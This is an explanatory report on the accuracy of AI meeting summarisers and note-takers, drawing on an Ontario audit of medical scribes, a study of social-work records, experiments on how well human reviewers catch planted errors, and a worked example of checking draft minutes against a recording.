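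After the early mistakes, Civic Sunlight partnered with a local newspaper, the Midcoast Villager, whose reporters use the summaries to find out which meetings deserve a closer look. The paper doesn't have the staff to cover every town, and without the summaries, imperfect as they are, many public meetings would get no coverage. The number of journalists in Maine has fallen from 2,600 to just over 700 in 25 years.

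The newsletters also link each summary to the matching point in the meeting video. Readers can use the link to check a claim quickly, but this only helps if they already doubt the claim.

### Twenty medical note-takers in Ontario

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's file. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested such programs before approving their vendors. It gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings of conversations between a health professional and a patient. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. In May 2026 the Auditor General of Ontario, Shelley Spence, reported what the evaluators had found in the notes from the 20 approved vendors.

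All 20 systems made errors. Nine fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Some notes included "no masses found", although the recordings contained no such finding. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

Accounts of the omissions differ. *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), a news report, gives 17 of 20 as the number of systems that missed important details about patients' mental health. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting at which Spence spoke, gives 30%, which would be six. Both figures come from the audit. Seventeen systems missed key details in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. The other eleven therefore did so in only one, which makes

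11 + (2 × 6) = 23

deficient notes out of 40. The audit does not break down the fabrications in this way, but nine systems with two notes each must have produced between 9 and 18 notes with invented content, or 22.5 to 45% of the total.

Similar errors occur in meeting summaries. An invented blood test resembles an invented task, and drug names are technical terms, which speech recognisers often get wrong. The published comments cover only the finished notes, so we can't tell from them whether a wrong drug came from the recogniser or the language model. A simulated consultation should be easier to transcribe than a project team sharing one microphone. But two recordings are too few to show much about how any single product performs.

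Accuracy had little influence on which vendors won approval. It counted for 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 159, or 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Because Supply Ontario set no minimum accuracy score, a vendor could get zero and still reach the 371 points needed.

Vendors also processed the recordings themselves and submitted the notes with a signed statement that they had not edited them. According to the audit, a vendor could have run a recording through the software several times or altered the notes. If any did, the software was less accurate than the results suggest. Supply Ontario agreed to consider live demonstrations and to set minimum scores in future, but it rejected the recommendation to give accuracy more weight.

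The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors arose in testing, not in real use, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). The test cannot show how many wrong drugs ended up in patients' files. But doctors can't reliably catch errors unless they read the notes carefully, and the province did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended that the software require this confirmation. Supply Ontario accepted the recommendation but promised only to find out whether it was feasible for future purchases.

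Will Falk, a consultant in Toronto, objected that the audit describes software from 2024 and that better systems have appeared since. The software's age is a fair objection because the tests took place before the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, and the counts should not be used to judge the software doctors have in December 2026. But in *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, Falk also says that the scribes "probably still do" hallucinate, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes.

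Clinicians who use scribes mostly like them. Crawford said they save doctors about five hours of clerical work a week. The C.D. Howe Institute reports on a national programme that offered primary care clinicians a free licence for a year and attracted more than 10,000 registrations within two weeks. In an independent evaluation, about 90% of the clinicians called the tool valuable and about three-quarters said it saved them time. Roughly a fifth of those who saved time used that time to see or take on more patients. These are the clinicians' own assessments, so they don't account for errors the clinicians failed to notice.

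### Social workers' records in England and Scotland

Social work comes closer to ordinary meetings. Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland uses an automatic note-taker for team meetings, supervision sessions and meetings that plan a child's care. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a study of such tools in February 2026. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who used the tools. The interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care law organisation.

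The most alarming error in the study was a false mention of suicidal thoughts, which a social worker found in the draft record of a conversation that had not touched on the subject. The charity CARE (2026) writes that such warnings have appeared in official records. However, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described a case in which the social worker removed the passage before the record went into the authority's system. He was speaking in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care.

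Interviewees also told the researchers about misspelt names and records that named the wrong people. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026), the institute's associate director, mentions "gibberish" around names. In other records, the software included trivia. Bruff gives the example of a record that mentions the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker needed it to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing their child. Such a record can obscure the reason for the visit even if every line is accurate.

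None of the interviewees believed errors had slipped into their own records, but some worried about what they saw in their colleagues' work. This is weak evidence of how often errors occur, because people cannot report the errors they miss, and the time they spent checking varied from minutes to hours. Local authorities could have measured the errors, but Bruff said their evaluations tend to focus on time saved. According to Parker, the authorities also lack detailed information on how the tools compare in accuracy.

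The Ontario audit counted faulty systems in a test with simulated consultations, and the Ada Lovelace study collected social workers' experiences. Neither measured an error rate for meetings with several people. Together they show that invented statements and wrong names occur in professional use, but not how many such errors an office should expect in its own minutes.

The social workers were still overwhelmingly enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent writing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. A few had checked so thoroughly that they saved no time. Some could keep normal working hours for the first time in years. According to Parker, social workers spend only around 20% of their working week face to face with the people they support.

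Stephen Morgan, who heads social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that staff in a pilot team had saved up to nine hours a week on average. Conversations also improved because supervisors and social workers no longer had to stop talking to write down agreed actions. Some staff said note-taking had used up 30 to 40% of the time in complex meetings. Morgan's council requires a member of staff to edit every note and take responsibility for it. It has trained 1,100 people to use the tool, which is optional, and about 300 use it regularly.

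Automatic records also need to be compared with the notes people actually write, which may not be very good. Parker suggests that the tools, used responsibly, may produce records as good as a stretched social worker's own notes, or better. Testing this would require comparing both kinds of record with a recording of the same conversation, since interviews cannot settle it.

People described in such records seem willing to accept the tools on certain conditions. At the same webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York presented an experiment with carers in England. The carers read about a care needs assessment in which a social worker took notes by hand, used automatic notes and checked them, or used automatic notes with no mention of a check. When no check was mentioned, ratings were much lower on almost every measure. Checked automatic notes were rated higher than handwritten notes on transparency,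 but lower on privacy and on whether the process treated the person as more than a case. The experiment measured attitudes to an imagined assessment, so it cannot show whether checking made the notes more accurate.

### When the notes become evidence

Care records can end up in court. Bruff considers it an open question how much weight a court should give to an automatic record compared with one a person wrote. It is also unclear who is accountable if an error in the record leads to a wrong decision about someone's care.

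For now, most of the responsibility falls on the social workers. The Ada Lovelace study found that they assume full responsibility, as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Another passage of the study, quoted in BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, says that they could face professional or legal consequences for the software's inaccuracies, and that people who receive care may need the records years later to understand what happened to them or to seek redress. By then, few of those involved may remember the conversation well enough to correct a false line.

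Some police forces have banned automatic note-taking tools from meetings with social workers and children because they doubt the tools' accuracy. Some local authorities forbid them for tasks that the law requires the authority to carry out. England's health service allows them with restrictions. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, under guidance from April 2025, NHS organisations should use only systems registered as medical devices, and vendors must meet clinical requirements meant to establish accuracy.

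Social workers do not necessarily use products from that register, so police, nurses and social workers who meet to discuss a child may have three different sets of rules about the notes. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) also highlights the study's finding that care organisations are not fully assessing or reducing the risks.

The Chartered Governance Institute explains that a company's board minutes are legal evidence of what the directors decided. Boards usually approve minutes at the next meeting. If the directors overlook a false decision in an automatic draft, their approval makes it part of the company's official account. Even if they correct it, the first version may survive in somebody's inbox, leaving the company with two conflicting accounts of the meeting.

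Corporate lawyers have begun to remove automatic note-takers from meetings, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). Sandle (2026), in *AI note‑takers in the boardroom*, warns companies not to mistake convenience for compliance. The lawyers worry largely about confidentiality, which an accurate note can breach as easily as an inaccurate one. Inaccuracy is a separate risk. If a recap lists as approved something the directors only discussed, an opponent in a lawsuit could quote it against them, and they would have to explain why their company's notes are wrong.

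A recording would usually settle such a dispute, if the company has kept it. Microsoft's recap without a transcript leaves no recording to check. The directors would have to rely on their own notes and on their memories, which may have changed after they read the false line.

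## What does human review catch, and what should a reviewer check?

People who compare AI-written text with its source find most of the errors, but they miss enough for a wrong name or a false decision to get through. In one experiment, reviewers who had the source found about three-quarters of the planted errors, while those who had only another AI's explanation found about two in five. Officials in Ontario and Scotland gave the common reply that somebody will check the output, but how well that works depends on who checks and what they check against.

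### How many errors do reviewers find?

Human review works only if the reviewer actually does it and can spot the errors. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out that research on medical note-takers has mostly measured time and workload. They say no study has measured whether trainee doctors catch the errors in the AI-written notes they sign.

The closest experiment used news articles instead of minutes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people in the United States to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The facts included where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some with plausible false ones, so that on average 30% were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each fact, and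 a third saw a language model's explanation of each fact.

The groups were about equally accurate overall, but this hides a large difference in the errors they found. If A is the share of judgements that were right and P is the share of answers that people accepted, then the share of errors they found is

D = 0.5 + (A − P) / 0.6

because 30% of the answers were wrong. For the full article, this gives 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) / 0.6, or about 74%. The last two columns of the table are derived in this way from the published averages.

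| What the reviewer had | Seconds per answer | Judgements right | Errors found | Correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

Reviewers who saw the AI explanation were the fastest and missed the most errors, yet they were as confident as the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI explanations, since the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones. A model told to look for faults might help more. The reviewers were also members of the public with no stake in the result, and someone whose own tasks are in the minutes may read more carefully.

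The best result for human review comes from medicine, where it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of 57 studies (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026). The percentages presumably refer to notes with at least one such error. If so, about one in eight of the faulty notes was still faulty after human review. The result concerns misheard words and may not hold for statements that a language model has invented.

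Expertise helps, but experts still follow wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was an AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, so the radiologists had some reason to trust the rest. Reviewers may come to trust a meeting summariser in the same way after a few weeks of correct minutes.

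Fluent text may make reviewers more likely to miss errors, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Raka and colleagues argue that writing a note forces the author to select and order the facts, while reading a finished one encourages quick acceptance. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluent AI text plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Do people check at all?

A survey by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft gives some idea of how often people think critically about AI output at work. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to describe three tasks each. They reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59%.

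The 59% figure is a share of tasks rather than workers, so the same person may have checked a report and accepted an email without checking it. It also covers more than checking, because the researchers counted setting a clear goal and improving the prompt as critical thinking. When the respondents described what they did, 114 of the 319 mentioned comparing the output with other sources.

People who had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability were more likely to. These are correlations in self-reports, and they don't show how many errors people missed. Respondents who had not thought critically gave reasons such as time pressure. These also apply to checking minutes, since few people want to spend the half hour after a meeting going back over it.

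Family doctors also vary in how often they correct AI notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners that included 141 users of AI note-takers, 44% said they find errors in 10 to 30% of the notes. About 41% correct nearly every note, while 16% correct a tenth of them or fewer. A survey cannot show whether the doctors who correct few notes have better software, have simpler consultations, or read less carefully.

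A general warning on the notes probably won't help much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while cues about where an AI tends to fail looked more promising. For minutes, such a cue could be a reminder to check who owns each task. Baeuerle and colleagues noticed that engineers they had told about possible errors were more willing to correct small mistakes in the summaries, while engineers they hadn't told were disappointed sooner.

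### Why omissions and plausible names slip through

O'Kane and colleagues say omissions in medical notes may be particularly hard to spot because a reader has to remember or work out what should be there. Checking the transcript may not reveal them either, because it can have gaps too. In one of the British conversations Harrington and colleagues examined, the recogniser skipped eleven seconds of speech, or about 50 words.

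A wrong name is hard to spot when it fits the sentence. Harrington and colleagues judged that 26.5% of the substitutions in their transcripts changed the meaning but made sense and sounded like the original. That is about 210 errors in some 65 minutes of speech, or three a minute. Most would never reach a summary, but some were the kind that matters in a meeting record. "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that", and "both of us" became "both of you", which could move a task from the speaker to the listener.

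Listening to the recording does not always expose such errors, because the transcript influences what people hear, an effect called priming. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, found that a transcript can make people hear its words in unclear police recordings, and that listeners' confidence does not reliably show whether they are right. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues describe, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns, even though the audio was good, which should reduce priming. Harrington and colleagues, who are trained in phonetics, also missed several errors in their own first rounds of checking.

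Someone who attended the meeting knows things that are in neither the transcript nor the recording. In the earlier example, Ruth looked at Omar when she asked for the drawings, and Omar nodded. An absent colleague who plays the recording hears the question but no answer. Ruth knows whom she asked, and whether the group dropped the printed manual or just moved on to the packaging.

Someone who missed the meeting can catch a deadline in the past or a name that nobody at the company has, but has no memory of the discussion to compare with a plausible line. An assistant who was not in the room is therefore a poor choice of reviewer, however careful. Reading a false summary can change what attendees remember, so they should write down the main decisions and tasks before they open the draft.

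### Correcting the notes during the meeting

The best time to correct an error may be during the meeting itself. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets participants correct who said what. Each person first records a few seconds of speech with their name. During the meeting, the software transcribes the conversation, assigns each passage to a voice, and shows a short summary after every ten utterances. If the summary credits Sara with Rosa's point, a participant can say a wake word and then point out the mistake. A language model then finds the passage, reassigns it to Rosa and, if its length is suitable, stores it as another sample of her voice.

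The researchers tested the system on 16 AMI meetings, about nine hours in all. GPT-4o took the place of real users, comparing each summary with the correct transcript and writing the corrections. The table shows how much speech was attributed to the wrong speaker, excluding passages where people talked over one another.

| Version | Speech given to the wrong speaker |
| --- | --- |
| Software alone | 22.1% |
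| With automatic splitting of passages that mix voices | 17.3% |
| With splitting and corrections | 17.7% |
| With splitting, corrections and new voice samples | 10.4% |

The corrections themselves did not reduce the total. Nearly all the benefit of human involvement came from the new voice samples, which helped the software avoid later errors. But the measure counts seconds of speech, and correcting who made one short promise can matter more to the meeting record than correcting who spoke during a minute of small talk.

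Three of the researchers also tried a simpler prototype in their own discussions, totalling 51 minutes. They made 13 corrections, which took just under four minutes, or 7.8% of the time. The software detected the wake word in nine of the 13. At the same rate, corrections in a one-hour meeting of four people would take almost five minutes, or about 19 minutes of working time across the group. The prototype often failed to recognise non-English names, so a correction such as "it was Eilidh" might fail for the same reason as the original transcript. The system also does not correct misheard words, so "Harvest" would stay "Harvest".

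A chair can get some of the benefit without special software by stating the outcome before moving on: "So Omar sends the drawings, and the manual is still open." Anyone who disagrees can object at once, and the transcript then contains a plain sentence for the language model to use.

### Revision by the convener

Baeuerle and colleagues' design for AutoMeet leaves correction until after the meeting. The person who called the meeting checks the draft for accuracy and completeness and removes any remaining personal data before the minutes go into a database that a chatbot can search. Waiting also lets the summariser use the slides, which often arrive only after the meeting.

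The convener is a sensible choice of reviewer because they attended the meeting and usually know the purpose of each item. Choosing the convener also makes it clear who is responsible. Six of the engineers in the survey said that minutes go unwritten because it is unclear who should write them, and a review could go undone for the same reason. However, Baeuerle and colleagues built only the summariser and the chatbot, and did not measure how many errors conveners find.

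Two features of the design make the convener's job harder. The summariser leaves out names to protect privacy, so the convener has to add the owner of every task. The engineers also wanted the software to delete the recording after processing it, and rated this and compulsory approval of the minutes as equally important. If the software deletes the recording before the review, the convener has to rely on memory and the transcript. Deleting it after the participants have approved the minutes would meet both requirements.

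### Reviewing one set of minutes

The following minutes are constructed and combine several errors from the earlier examples. Ruth, the reviewer, chaired a one-hour meeting with Omar and Eilidh; Jonas was absent. Before opening the draft, Ruth spends three minutes listing the decisions and tasks she remembers.

| Draft | After review |
| --- | --- |
| Decision: Hayley will move the Harvest launch to 9 March. | Open: Eilidh might move the Tarvos launch to 9 March, if the supplier agrees. |
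| The new sensor costs €90. | The new sensor costs €19. |
| Decision: Drop the printed manual. | Open: Whether to drop the printed manual. |
| Eilidh to send the supplier the drawings by Friday. | Omar to send the supplier the drawings. No deadline agreed. |
| (Nothing) | Omar to renew the safety certificate by the end of February. |

Ruth starts with the names, because a wrong name affects everything else in a line. She compares them with the attendance list and the agenda. Hayley did not attend, and Harvest was not on the agenda. Both names could still be right, since people often discuss absent colleagues and other projects. Ruth plays the passage to check and hears "Eilidh" and "Tarvos". The drawings line is wrong but passes this check because Eilidh was at the meeting.

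Ruth checks figures and dates next. She plays each passage and writes down the number she hears before looking at the draft again, which should reduce the draft's influence on what she hears. She hears "nineteen", not "ninety". The date, 9 March, is correct. Errors in figures can be large. O'Kane and colleagues mention a recogniser that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

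For each decision, Ruth keeps listening until the subject changes, because an objection or a condition may come later. The launch depends on the supplier, and nobody agreed to drop the manual, so both items are still open. For each task, she listens for someone accepting it. Nobody accepts the drawings task aloud, but Ruth remembers asking Omar. The Friday deadline comes from her own remark about seeing a client, so she deletes it.

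She looks for missing items only after that. The safety certificate is on the list she made from memory but not in the draft. She finds the passage by searching the transcript for "certificate" and confirms the date from the recording. If the recogniser had misheard that word, she would have had to search for something said nearby. She also checks that each agenda item has an outcome, even if the outcome is that the group ran out of time.

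Finally, Ruth sends the minutes to Omar and Eilidh and asks each to confirm the lines with their name. This guards against her own mistakes, such as remembering a discussion as ending the way she wanted. Omar may not have read the message, so she marks his tasks as unconfirmed until he replies. She sends the minutes to Jonas and the task program only after that.

### How long does the review take?

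No study has timed this procedure, so this is an estimate. It assumes a one-hour meeting, minutes of about 430 words with twelve passages to check, and a link from each line to the recording. Readers in the experiment by Irons and colleagues needed 33 seconds per answer when they had the right paragraphs in front of them. Reviewers can't skim audio, so the estimate allows a minute for each passage.

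| Step | Minutes |
| --- | --- |
| List decisions and tasks from memory | 3 |
| Compare names with the attendance list and agenda | 2 |
| Check twelve passages against the recording | 12 |
| Look for missing items | 3 |
| Correct the text | 5 |
| Total | 25 |

If writing the minutes by hand from notes would take 45 minutes, the software saves 20. Approval by the participants should take about as long in both cases, so the comparison leaves it out. More generally, with n passages that take t minutes each,

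review time = 13 + n × t

Without links to the recording, finding and playing a passage might take three minutes instead of one. The review would then take 13 + 12 × 3 = 49 minutes, slightly longer than writing the minutes by hand. A practised minute-taker who needs only 25 minutes to write them by hand would save nothing even with the links. However, the software also frees somebody from taking notes during the meeting, a benefit the estimate does not include.

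Experience with other AI drafts also suggests modest savings. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts of replies to patients saved clinicians about 20 seconds per message, or 7%, but that reviewing the drafts may offset this. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports a later analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that such drafts often missed clinical context and could in some cases add editing work. In simulated consultations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

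Showing reviewers the relevant source text can save them time. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting this text reduced legal experts' editing time, but notes that the experts still have to find the correction and make it themselves.

Correcting the whole transcript first would take too long, as the annotators of the ELITR meetings needed about four times the length of the meeting. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites research showing that correcting a transcript is quicker than typing a new one only if the error rate is below 30%. The commercial services that transcribed the NOTSOFAR-1 meetings from one distant microphone all had error rates slightly above that. Checking only the passages the minutes are based on avoids most of this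 work.

### When is unreviewed output good enough?

Nobody needs to spend 25 minutes checking notes they use only to jog their own memory. If Eilidh attended the meeting and uses the summary to recall the topics, she will recognise many of the errors, and the rest affect nobody else. She should still check a date or a promise before acting on it.

Unreviewed output also works well as an index to a recording. Someone who wants to hear the discussion of the sensor can search for "sensor" and play the passage. A false line then wastes only a minute or two, because the listener relies on the recording, not the summary. Searching for names is less reliable. If the recogniser wrote "Harvest" throughout, a search for "Tarvos" finds nothing, and the user may wrongly conclude that nobody mentioned the project.

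Someone who missed a meeting can use an unreviewed summary to decide whether to play the recording or whom to ask about the meeting, but cancelling a print order based on that summary is riskier. Microsoft Research says the survey of knowledge workers suggests that people may review output less critically when a task seems low-stakes. That is reasonable as long as the stakes stay low, but private notes are easy to forward, and a colleague who receives an unchecked summary may treat it as the minutes.
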